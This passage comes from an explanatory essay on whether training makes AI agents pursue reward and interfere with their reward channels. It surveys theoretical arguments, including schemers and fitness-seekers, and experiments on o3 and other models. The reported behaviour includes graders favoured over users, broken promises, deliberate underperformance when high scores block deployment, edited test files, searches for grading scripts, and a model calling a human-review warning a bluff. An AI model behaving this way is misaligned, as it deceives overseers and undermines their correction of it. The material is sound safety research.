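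Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for an ideal imitator that, like AIXI, gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. For any hypothesis about how the cleaners behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until the lights turn green and then predicts that they will pursue the highest reward. Its program is longer only because it must also describe the green lights, the sum of rewards and a search. If that takes 20 bits, the second program has about a millionth of the first's weight. Past data cannot reduce this share, because the two programs have made identical predictions so far. Switching to the second behaviour therefore adds about 14 nats in total to the agent's KL divergence from the imitator, however long the agent continues.

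More training data hardly helps, because although it makes simple events that have never happened before harder to find, the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows extremely slowly. If the agent gets the most reward by controlling its reward channel, a limit loose enough to let it switch behavior when one such event occurs also lets it take control, even if no person in the data would have done so.

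#### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the original Mixtral model wrote the student's. A separate program rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The researchers limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

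The agents, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. An empty line from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used up much of the agents' permitted divergence from the base model. After that, the base model also predicted silence, so continuing added little divergence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original model's teacher over the 10-nat agent's in about 85 percent of pairs and over the 20-nat agent's in about 89 percent.

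An agent allowed 10 nats of total divergence from the base model can always do something that the base model does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even that small a share of real conversations. The agents had found a behaviour that was more likely under the base model's imitation of people than among real people. In longer conversations with the same total allowance of 20 nats, the share of empty replies rose, although the average divergence per token fell.

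The silent teacher exploits a badly chosen reward but does not interfere with the reward channel. The experiment also does not confirm that a policy becomes simple *because* it earns the most reward, which is the step that connects the theorem to reward interventions. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and consider current systems too weak to show the full failure.

One proposal is to use a more cautious imitator as the base policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses assigns, and asks a person for help when these probabilities add up to less than 1. As long as the true description of the trusted people is among the plausible hypotheses, any action they would never take gets zero probability, and no finite allowance for departing from the base policy permits it. Under green lights, the robot would have to ask a cleaner what to do. Nobody yet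 knows how to compute a good approximation of such an imitator for a large model.

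## Whether training makes a policy pursue reward

A planning agent is a risk to its reward channel only if it pursues reward, or something else that controlling the channel would help it get. A planner's designer writes its goal into the scoring rule. If a trained network learns to plan, it plans for whatever goal training has given it, and researchers disagree about how likely that goal is to be reward.

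### Turner's argument

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training is unlikely to make a policy pursue reward. Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. An agent could meet this definition by habit, without representing reward, so the term is broader than "reward-seeker".

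Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led it to do so, such as a rule to grab an object when the trash detector responds to it. Later the robot learns that pressing the button would strengthen whatever it had just done. Turner sees no reason for the robot to press it, because pressing would only make the robot more likely to press again, and nothing in its training has made it want that.

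The argument has four premises. First, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Second, a policy early in training doesn't think about reward, so reward has no such thoughts to strengthen. Third, selecting agents for high reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Fourth, an agent that has acquired other goals will avoid changes that would replace them, including changes it could cause by pressing its own reward button.

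The conclusion is only about an agent's main aim, since Turner expects intelligent agents to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward. A note added in September 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. Turner also accepts that AIXI and other hard-coded planners are exceptions because they search for the highest value of an explicit reward, so he does not dispute the case of the planning robot.

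Systems that combine search with a trained policy are harder to classify. Turner argues that AlphaZero as a whole does not aim at reward, because most of its strength comes from the trained network rather than from search that optimises the result of the game. Critics reply that, given enough time, the search would find the winning move even where the network was biased toward capturing pieces.

### Which thoughts reward can strengthen

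If the robot happens to put trash away in a blue room, we wouldn't expect it to start cleaning in order to see blue walls. Turner asks why we should expect it to start cleaning in order to get reward. An agent can most directly come to pursue reward if it already makes some decisions for the sake of reward. For example, someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may become more inclined to act on such thoughts, but most people eating pizza are thinking about the pizza or their friends.

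Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target* that training also builds computations that weren't there at the start. Early in training, the language model GPT-3 could have tracked only which words tend to occur together, but it came to use their meanings. Turner replied that training builds what helps with the choice at hand. A network rewarded for getting out of mazes needs to tell exits from walls, but not to represent the memory location that holds its reward.

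Turner has since weakened the first premise. The original essay described policy-gradient methods as reinforcing the computations that came before a reward, but in November 2022 Turner added a correction acknowledging that this is not true in general. These methods make certain actions more likely in certain situations, and the change to the network need not reinforce the reasoning that produced the action.

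Another commenter, Wei Dai, described how an agent might come to think about reward. If a curious agent receives its reward as one of its inputs, it may wonder what this number is, notice that it depends on its own behaviour, and consider whether to try to raise it. Even if the agent decides not to, a slightly different network would decide to try and would get more reward. Wei Dai concluded that training would therefore push the agent towards trying to raise its reward.

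Quintin Pope replied that a policy-gradient method doesn't look ahead in this way. If the agent never tries to raise the number, no reward can reinforce the attempt. Matthew Gray answered that the network might already contain a parameter that sets how much it cares about reward, and that the gradient would increase that parameter. Turner doubts that this would happen where a simpler habit already produces the same action. An agent that always grabs a lollipop when it sees one would not grab more lollipops if it also cared about reward, so training would not reinforce caring about reward.

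This defence works best for a network that starts from random parameters and learns a narrow task. A language model is trained on text about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins, so it can reason about its grader from the start. Turner acknowledges that starting from such a model changes the initial computations, but the essay does not analyse how.

### What accompanies reward

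If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. Turner concludes that selection by itself gives no reason to expect the agent to aim at reward rather than at the goal or red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, but most people don't treat that as their aim in life.

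Christiano replies that reward and the intended task almost never match perfectly. Suppose a supervisor rates the cleaning robot's work in a hundred rooms. In 95 of them the rating depends on the floor, but in the other five the supervisor looks only at the desk. A robot that aims at clean floors earns at most 95, while one that predicts what the supervisor will reward can earn 100. Training favours the second robot without relying on a rare lucky discovery, because the five rooms come up regularly. Lukas Finnveden similarly argued that a language model that learns from human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will like most.

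The five-point difference shows which way training pushes, but not what policy it produces. Steven Byrnes pointed out that reward and task may coincide in the first few examples, so that the agent comes to care about the task before it meets a case where they differ. Training methods also often penalize complicated networks, and that penalty could outweigh a small difference in reward. The robot could also earn all 100 points by learning to tidy the desk in rooms of a certain kind, without working out what the supervisor rewards.

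Christiano considers people weak evidence in either case, because human brains contain much besides reward learning and people do fairly strongly want children and grandchildren. Michael Cohen adds in his interview with Hear This Idea that evolution is slow and still acting on humans. Future training methods should discard policies that earn less reward much faster.

Researchers add another layer of selection by trying many training methods, keeping those whose agents earn high scores and dropping those whose agents get stuck in old habits. If today's methods don't produce agents that pursue reward effectively, researchers may keep changing them until some do. Turner accepts that such a method might exist, but thinks selection by researchers is probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward. A policy can earn the high scores researchers want without caring about reward itself.

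### An agent that guards its goals

Turner's last premise describes an agent much like the planner that locks the door to keep the technician away from its reward program. A robot that wants trash put away doesn't press the button, because it predicts that doing so would make it want to press the button and that it would then put away less trash.

Turner develops this with an agent that has so far earned a reward of 1 for each raspberry it reached. It now faces a maze that contains a blueberry worth 100. If it gets the blueberry, training will make it seek blueberries, and it will collect fewer raspberries. Turner argues that an agent able to foresee this could stay out of the maze, so the reward of 100 would never enter its training.

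Jacob Cannell found this combination of abilities bizarre. An agent that can predict how a reward would change it can also predict the reward, and Cannell expects any sensible agent with a world model to pursue it and would bet that EfficientZero, a planner related to MuZero, would take the blueberry. EfficientZero probably would, but it scores plans by predicted reward, so it is one of the exceptions Turner already allows. An agent that has learned to value only raspberries could predict the reward of 100 just as accurately and still have no reason to pursue it.

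Another objection, from Daniel Filan, is that training in a complicated environment should reinforce the habit of trying new things in case they turn out well, and an agent with that habit would eventually try the button. Turner expects the habit to become more selective with experience, just as a person can be curious about mathematics but not about a life of crime. Nobody has shown that training would produce this selectivity before the agent reaches the button.

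Even if the premise is right, the agent might still take control of its reward channel. Pope remarks in a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target* that the robot, even without wanting reward, would probably want to control the button so that nobody could use it to change its values.

### Finding out what counts as success

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen replies to Turner by returning to the agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games and must learn its goal from the score. Cohen proposes talking about observations like the score instead of "reward". Whatever the agent treats as evidence about its goal reaches it through some physical process, and the agent can interfere with that process. An assistant that learns what to do from hearing people say "perfect" could arrange to hear the word more often or tamper with the microphone.

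The dispute is partly about words. Turner would say that a chess program wants to win, while Cohen would say that it believes reward comes from winning. Cohen prefers this wording because it makes clear how strong a bias the program needs to ignore every other explanation of its rewards. Cohen thinks a more general agent with such a bias would do badly.

Suppose a game character has always found a star on the right side of the screen, and now the star is on the left. A sensible agent would try one direction and change its mind if it got no reward, while an agent convinced that its goal is to go right would keep failing. Cohen therefore expects the most capable agents to be open-minded about their goals, and this open-mindedness leads them to test whether they can produce the reward directly.

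This applies only to agents that see some sign of success while they work. In ordinary policy-gradient training, the reward goes to the training algorithm, and the policy may never observe it. A coding agent that runs tests and reads the results does see such a sign, as does an assistant that reads its user's reactions. But people often use feedback to learn what someone wants without coming to value the feedback itself. An agent could do the same if training gave it a suitable prior, like the learner that visits the user to find out about rocks and diamonds.

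### A causal graph of training

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris bring the two sides into one framework in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They start from *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside an AI system that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it leads to cause training to strengthen it. To find out which patterns would gain most, they draw a causal graph of what the actions lead to. For a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, the main path is

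$$\text{actions} \to \begin{matrix}\text{tests passed}\\ \text{reward-model score}\end{matrix} \to \text{reward} \to \text{influence in deployment} \to \text{long-term outcomes}$$

*Influence in deployment* means that the pattern still affects what the system does once people use the system for real work. The term doesn't mean power over people, although a system might use this influence to gain power.

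A *motivation* is a pattern that favours actions predicted to lead to a particular result. To judge how well training would preserve a motivation, we find that result on the graph and ask whether pursuing it would also increase reward. Suppose an agent is motivated to raise the reward recorded in a log file. If it can only do so by passing tests, training strengthens the motivation. If it can edit the log without changing the reward that the algorithm uses, the edits don't increase the motivation's influence.

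Three kinds of motivation can fit training equally well under this graph:

- A reward-seeker aims at reward itself, so it does whatever earns most.
- A *schemer* aims at something further along the path. For example, it may want as many paperclips as possible in the long run. It needs influence in deployment to get them, and it needs reward to keep that influence.
- A mixture of motives aims at things that come before reward, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model. In the right proportions, these motives lead to the same actions as aiming at reward would.

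All three agents would behave the same way in training. But if some of the tests are wrong, an agent that wants to write correct code will fail them while a reward-seeker will pass them, so the agent with the motive the developers intended may earn less reward. The developers could reduce this disadvantage by correcting the tests, or by telling the agent during training to pass them even where they are wrong.

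#### What decides between motives that earn the same

When several motives earn the same reward, the one that training favours depends on how likely each was at the start. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026) derives this from the policy-gradient formula, in which the push towards an option is its probability multiplied by its advantage over the average reward. Suppose a network acts from a wish to help 30 percent of the time and from a wish for reward 20 percent of the time. Both motives always earn a reward of 1, and the network earns 0 the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.5, so the push is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 towards helping and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 towards reward. The more likely motive gains more at every step, so its lead keeps growing.

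If the starting probabilities were reversed, the wish for reward would become dominant. The two networks would improve at the same rate in training and behave differently only in new situations. Chance also matters, because a real algorithm learns from a limited number of attempts, so a few early successes can determine which motive becomes dominant. A behaviour that starts out more likely doesn't keep its advantage if another behaviour earns more reward. Geodesic also simulated honest work that succeeds 80 percent of the time alongside a cheat that always succeeds. When the starting probability of cheating was low enough, the policy first learned to work honestly, but with continued training it eventually shifted to cheating.

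Mallen and Shlegeris list several other influences, which favour different kinds of policy. A single general aim may take fewer parameters than many special ones, which favours reward-seekers and schemers over mixtures. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways to aim at reward, which favours schemers. But a schemer has to work out each time that reward serves its goal, and if it always reaches the same answer, training may remove the extra step and leave a reward-seeker. Special habits are the quickest to compute, which favours mixtures. Current language models also stay close to the human text they first learned from, and many finish training without trying some of the cheats that would have earned more reward.

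Turner's supporters could point to a weakness in the framework. A single graph of causes and effects predicts little if each update depends heavily on the ones before it. For example, an agent that gets caught at a particular cheat early on may never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris consider such dependence somewhat plausible. They also leave out what an agent might conclude by reflecting on its own motives, which could matter a good deal in a more capable system.

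### Fitness-seekers

Aiming at reward is only one way to aim at what training selects. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen uses *fitness-seeker* for any agent whose final aim is either to keep its influence in deployment or to achieve something that closely causes that influence. Two kinds of fitness-seeker would treat the console quite differently.

A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants a high reward for its current episode. An episode is the set of actions that share one reward. If the seeker found a bug that let it overwrite the reward used in training, it would do so. It might do this even if it expected the developers to notice, because it doesn't care about later episodes. If it gets a separate reward for each small job, it has little time to interfere with anything beyond that job. Much more ambitious plans become worthwhile if it treats months of work as a single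 episode.

An *influence-seeker* tries to be the pattern that controls the system in deployment, and gives up reward if that helps. Suppose the developers run what Mallen calls an *honest test*. They put the cleaning robot in a sealed building with a working console and tell it truthfully that it may set its own reward and that the reward will count. A reward-on-the-episode seeker goes to the console if it believes the offer. An influence-seeker keeps cleaning because it expects the developers to retrain any robot that accepts.

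Developers who find a reward-seeker with this test may be tempted to train the robot until it passes. Mallen warns that this could produce an influence-seeker, or a reward-seeker that no longer believes such offers. The test is informative only as long as developers don't train against it.

A narrower variant, the *return-on-the-action seeker*, chooses each action only for the rewards that follow it. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode, in which case this agent behaves exactly like one that seeks reward for the whole episode. The two can behave differently if the training method gives different actions different rewards. Mallen thinks the narrower aim might be safer, since a single action can hardly take control of anything, although the actions might still cooperate.

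Real systems are unlikely to have motives this pure. A reward-on-the-episode seeker with a slight interest in long-term power would probably still accept the offer in an honest test, because the immediate reward is so large, but it might quietly undermine its developers when it would give up little by doing so. Mallen's sequel, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, published by Redwood Research, describes the misbehaviour of current systems as somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. For example, the systems write expected test results directly into their code or play down problems with their work.

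### A toy model of how reward-seeking spreads

Turner allows that a broad range of tasks might favour thoughts about reward, because such thoughts could earn reinforcement from mazes and sonnets alike, while a skill at mazes would earn it only from mazes. *Physics of RL* (2026) turns this idea into a mathematical model. In each training environment, the agent reasons about what will earn reward with probability *p*. Such attempts earn an average of *s*, and the others earn $\ell$, which reflects the agent's *local skill* in that environment. The expected reward is

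$$p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell$$

Training changes *p*, *s* and $\ell$ together. An attempt of either kind improves the skill it uses, so the commoner kind improves faster. What the agent learns in one environment also carries over to others, more for similar environments than for different ones. In the simplest case, *N* identical environments fully share what they teach about whether to reason about reward. If training follows the gradient, the logit of *p* then changes at a rate proportional to

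$$N\,p\,(1-p)\,(s-\ell)$$

Reward-seeking spreads only while it earns more than local skill, so whether it becomes common depends on how far it spreads before local skill catches up. Suppose *s* stays at 0.8, while $\ell$ starts at 0.2 and improves separately in each environment by the same gradient rule. If *p* starts at 1 percent and the agent trains in a single environment, *p* is still barely above 1 percent when local skill catches up. With about 26 environments, *p* passes one half before then. If *p* starts at 0.1 percent, it takes about 260 environments for *p* to pass one half before local skill catches up.

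*Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern in simulations where both skills can improve. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be before reward-seeking takes over. The boundary is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. The pattern also held when the environments differed from one another, as long as reasoning about reward helped on average and carried over at least as well as local skills did.

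The model's conclusion depends mostly on those conditions, and nobody has yet established that they hold in large training runs. The model assumes that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, that the effects of different environments add up, and that local skills never help an agent that reasons about reward. One commenter suggested that reasoning about reward might depend on local skill, in which case it would bring little benefit of its own. For example, a robot that correctly guesses that its supervisor checks the desks still has to know how to tidy a desk. *Physics of RL* proposes testing the assumptions on small language models in which researchers can measure or set each quantity.

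The model also doesn't separate reasoning about what a grader wants from interfering with the grader. A robot might do a lot of this reasoning without ever considering interference, and it could behave well if it reasons about what a good grader would reward. To predict a reward intervention, we would also need to know whether the robot treats reward as the supervisor's approval or as the number that the console sends to the algorithm.

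### What a policy does with a new fact about its reward

Suppose a trained cleaning robot can plan and has never touched the console. It now learns that the console sets its reward. What it does next depends on what it pursues:

| What the robot pursues | What it does about the console |
|---|---|
| Clean floors | leaves it alone, or guards it against changes that would give the robot other aims |
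| Reward in the current episode | changes the program if it expects the higher reward to count |
| Influence in deployment | changes the program only if that would help it stay in use |
| A long-term goal of its own | does whatever serves the goal, which may mean waiting |
| A mixture of narrow motives | keeps cleaning, unless one of the motives happens to favour the console |

Turner expects the robot to leave the console alone, or at most guard it, because training strengthened its thoughts about dirt and floors. On this view, understanding the console protects the robot. Turner advises developers to keep the reward button away from an AI system until the system can predict what pressing the button would do to it, much as parents keep cocaine away from a small child. Turner is also less confident than before that trained networks will have strong goals of their own, and now expects the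 most important systems to be language models combined with tools and other software.

If Christiano's argument is right, the second row becomes more likely the longer training goes on and the more often reward departs from the task. In that case, the robot would already be choosing actions by the reward it expects, so learning a fact about the console could change its plans at once. The better it understood the console, the more dangerous it would be. If the toy model is right, the robot is more likely to go to the console after training on hundreds of different jobs than after training on one.

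Cohen expects a capable robot to treat the new fact as a hypothesis about its goal and to test that hypothesis by changing the program once. Mallen and Shlegeris do not commit to one prediction, because the robot's past behaviour fits several rows of the table. They would consider how the robot was likely to reason before training and which motives the training could have distinguished between.

All these predictions are about the robot's first visit. Turner and the critics agree that if the robot changes the program and the higher reward reaches the training algorithm, training will make another visit more likely, whatever the reason for the first.

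## What language models do when told how they are rewarded

The trained cleaning robot is imaginary, but researchers can put language models in much the same position. These models learn facts from text, so an experimenter can tell a model what its *grader* (the automated process that scores its work) rewards, then watch its next choice without giving it new rewarded practice, as in the devaluation test with rats. If the model's behaviour changes, it has used the fact. That doesn't prove that it pursues reward, and it usually doesn't involve tampering, because in most of these experiments the model can raise its score only by giving a different answer and can't change how the grader works.

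### Two copies of a model with opposite beliefs

The simplest way to tell a model about its grader is in the prompt, but a capable model may doubt an odd claim there, or recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers hope to see. Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, instilled beliefs through training instead. In their method, *synthetic document finetuning*, one language model writes documents, such as blog posts, memos and academic papers, that treat a claim as true, and another model trains on predicting their text. They used about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, for each belief.

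The beliefs were about coding style. A Python programmer can build a list with a one-line *comprehension* or with a loop, put text in single or double quotes, and catch errors or let them stop the program. None of these options is the correct one, so a model that changes its style after this training probably does so to suit someone.

It is harder to find out whom a model is trying to please. In an early experiment, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that a fictional EU law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. A model that learns what its grader prefers could similarly assume that users prefer the same thing, and change its style to please them.

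The researchers therefore instilled two conflicting beliefs at once. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers a certain style, such as comprehensions, and that another party prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy uses that style in a share $p_1$ of its attempts and the second in a share $p_2$, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

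The gap is positive if the model follows the grader's preferences over the other party's. The logit scale, which is logarithmic, keeps a rise from 90 to 99 percent from looking smaller than a rise from 50 to 60. The other party was the worldwide community of people who use coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, or the EU law, a control that should matter little. The documents described only what each party rewards or prefers. If they had also described AI systems acting on those preferences, a model could have changed its style by imitating those systems.

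To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it was trained to please. Swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed how often the grader-pleasing version used comprehensions by 81 percentage points. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader. The original model had favoured the grader more, so the method detected the shift towards users but did not identify them as the party this version was trained to please. The method is probably more reliable for comparing two stages of a model than for finding which party a single model favours most.

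### How o3 changed during training

The main subject was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Højmark and colleagues took four *checkpoints*, or saved versions, from a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities, before any safety training. They made 36 retrained copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the grader's advantage over each of the other parties grew from the early to the late checkpoint. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed much less. The growth in the grader's advantage was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on exercises from a standard coding benchmark. On tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank.

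The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, a model needs a file-editing tool to finish a programming task, but it can get the necessary rights only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which each copy broke its promise:

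| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

On the logit scale, the gap is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The belief that the grader rewards finishing the task made little difference to the late checkpoint, which had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents. Nearly all of the effect came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model keep its promise even though the same copy had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which a model can avoid bad consequences only by falsifying regulatory reports.

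This experiment is the best available evidence that a fact about reward can influence a language model's actions even if the model was never rewarded for acting on it. But it can't be used to distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer. It also doesn't involve a reward intervention, because a model that breaks a promise to finish its task doesn't change the grader.

The evidence most closely linked to tampering comes from two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. This was a reward intervention, because the tests determined the reward. The researchers instilled the usual beliefs about coding style in these models and in the originals. For comprehensions, the average difference in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that edited tests. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The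 documents used to instil the beliefs never mentioned editing tests, and a narrow habit of editing test files would not by itself make a model's code depend on whether a grader prefers comprehensions. At least in gpt-oss-120b, reinforcement for tampering seems to have had a broader effect than that habit.

### Other explanations for the trend

The late checkpoint might respond more to beliefs about the grader because it remembers the documents better. All four checkpoints recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly when asked directly, but the late checkpoint mentioned the documents more often than the early one while working. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only attempts in which the model's reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. They still estimated a probability of at least 99.7 percent that the grader gap had grown against each of the other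 parties. But on ten of the task sets, this filter kept at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's attempts, so the check used very few cases.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, which also appeared among attempts of similar length. Simple imitation doesn't explain it either, because every checkpoint trained on the same kind of documents, and none of those documents showed an AI system following its grader.

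A more serious possibility is that models readily associate writing code with graders. In its reasoning, o3 mentioned the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's, and almost never those of users, the leadership or the EU. This may be because the grader's preferences influenced it most, or because code is closely associated with tests and scores. The researchers suggest testing the grader's preferences against Python's official style guide, which is even more closely tied to code, but they haven't done so. The result on falsified reports is some evidence against the second explanation because that experiment was not mainly about programming.

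All the evidence on o3 comes from one training run, and most of it from short tasks. The researchers also had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. If the method found nothing in a new model, that might be because the model doesn't seek reward or because the recipe doesn't suit it. Retraining could also have changed the copies in unintended ways, and the researchers did not check for this on a broad range of unrelated prompts. They did check whether the models doubted the documents, and in about 80,000 attempts they found one in which a model wrote that the information might be a red herring, though a model can have doubts without writing them down.

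### Earlier experiments with documents

In a 2025 study of hidden objectives, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues used the same kind of training to instil beliefs about what *reward models*, the learned graders that developers use in training, rate highly. Højmark and colleagues report that the models then behaved in line with those beliefs. This shows that models can use such knowledge even when they have learned it only from text. But a model that learns only what a reward model rates highly may take this for what people want, just as the leadership-pleasing model assumed that its leaders would endorse EU law. An experiment can show that a model pursues reward only if it makes the model choose between its grader and the people it works for.

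Imitation is a bigger problem for the Anthropic study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, also from 2025, in which training on documents about reward hacking could raise or lower how often a model hacked. Text about AI systems that cheat contains information about both what earns reward and how AI systems behave. A language model learns by predicting text, so it may come to act like the systems described in its training documents without expecting any reward. The study therefore doesn't show that the model hacks because of what it believes about its reward.

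### The same beliefs in a prompt

Højmark and colleagues also tried the simpler method of stating the conflicting preferences in the prompt. Both the early and the late o3 checkpoint usually did what the grader was said to prefer, but this time the tendency didn't clearly grow with training. When the user's message described a conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, swapping their preferences changed the early checkpoint's behaviour by 50 percentage points and the late one's by 48. When the same information was in the instructions that a developer or OpenAI places before the user's message, the early checkpoint's behaviour changed more than the late one's.

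The results for GPT-5.5, a later model that had been through safety training, were even harder to interpret. When the preferences were in the user's message, the model favoured the grader by 19 points in one comparison and 40 in another. After the researchers added a short label calling the task a "subtle bug", it went against the grader by 9 and 5 points.

The researchers think the prompt method fails because models increasingly reason about the test. In a few attempts, a model wrote that the stated grader might be a trap. The late o3 checkpoint also followed ordinary instructions less well than the early one, which would make it respond less to any stated preference. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers trust the document method partly because it shows the increase in reward-seeking they expected. The methods disagree, which is a reason to treat the trend in o3 with some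 caution until someone measures it in other training runs.

### Reasoning about reward during o3's training

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines o3's written reasoning over the same stretch of training. The paper uses *metagaming* to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. In one test, a model fills in a private survey and then has to give a safety board a copy. The model is metagaming if it reasons about whether a hidden program will compare the two versions, even if no such program exists.

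On tests of whether o3 behaved as intended, the share of attempts in which it recognised this kind of test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although none of its training tasks so far had been of this kind. The share stayed at zero on tests of engineering skill, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase, because in the test with falsified reports metagaming became steadily more common while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

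The model's incentives also affected how much it reasoned about being evaluated. In a question-and-answer test, o3 learned that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. It reasoned about being evaluated more and more over the course of training, but this increase did not occur when a score below the threshold blocked deployment instead.

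OpenAI later gave o3 safety training and released it. This affected metagaming very differently from test to test:

| Test | Metagaming late in capabilities training | Metagaming in the released model |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Falsified reports | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In the test with falsified reports, misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent over the same period. The model may have become honest for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell which. In the question-and-answer test, the model did badly on purpose 10.8 percent of the time, up from 1.7 percent.

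#### Why the reasoning is hard to interpret

Passages that look like plain statements of motive, such as the late checkpoint's "we only care about grade for this conversation" in the survey test, usually appear among many conflicting ones. The model goes back and forth between guesses about who might be checking and what they would approve of, and its final action often doesn't follow from any one of them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found that in the survey test o3 reasoned about more and more possible sources of reward, while its rate of misbehaviour ended up close to where it had started. If the reasoning consistently drove the misbehaviour, we would expect the two to change together.

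o3's vocabulary also makes its reasoning hard to interpret. As training went on, it increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for some outside judge of its work. In passages related to deception, evaluation or alignment, it wrote "Redwood", apparently after Redwood Research, more often than "OpenAI". It also used "training" and "evaluation" almost interchangeably, so it is hard to tell whether it believed that its answer would affect its training. A language model can carry out a search in writing, but readers of these transcripts often can't tell whether that search produced the action.

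Højmark and colleagues report that in tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints looked for grading scripts or similar files in roughly a quarter to a third of attempts, and the late checkpoint did so more often. Reading a grading script gives a model the knowledge it would need for a reward intervention, but is not itself an intervention.

Researchers can also examine the network itself. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5 percent of a sample of training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic weakened the internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the representation than anything a model writes,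 because the researchers changed the representation and saw the effect. It still doesn't show what the model was pursuing, since even a student who wants to learn the subject may do worse in an exam without knowing how the examiner awards marks.

### A number and a stray reward field

Because o3's reasoning was hard to read, researchers used a much simpler test. A user asks for a random odd number, but the prompt also contains a stray block of data about a grader that rewards even numbers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment with opposite beliefs, gives an example in which a late o3 checkpoint reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

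*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes many variants of this test. With most wordings, the late checkpoint followed the hint about reward instead of the user's request more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. Some of the variants address other explanations for this behaviour:

| Possible explanation | Change to the prompt | What the late checkpoint did |
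|---|---|---|
| It follows any hint it finds | Rename the reward field "cost" or "loss" | Stopped following the hint |
| The hint is too obvious to ignore | Write the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is extremely hard to read | Decoded the hint and followed it |
| It doesn't realise that the user would object | State that following the hint would be misaligned and unwanted | Still followed it in some attempts |
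| It expects nobody to notice | Announce that a person will read its reasoning if it disobeys the user | Still followed it in some attempts |

In some attempts with the last change, the model concluded that the announcement was a bluff, reasoning that nobody would have time to review so many answers.

The first row is the most informative, because it shows that the model represented what the reward field meant and that this influenced its answer. But the model might have treated the prompt as a puzzle and the reward field as the best clue to what the puzzle's author wanted. *A Toy Environment* warns that the test measures which reading of the prompt a model favours. A model told that odd numbers will get it shut down won't necessarily believe this. In every variant, the model only chose a number, so the test doesn't show whether it would change the grader if it could.

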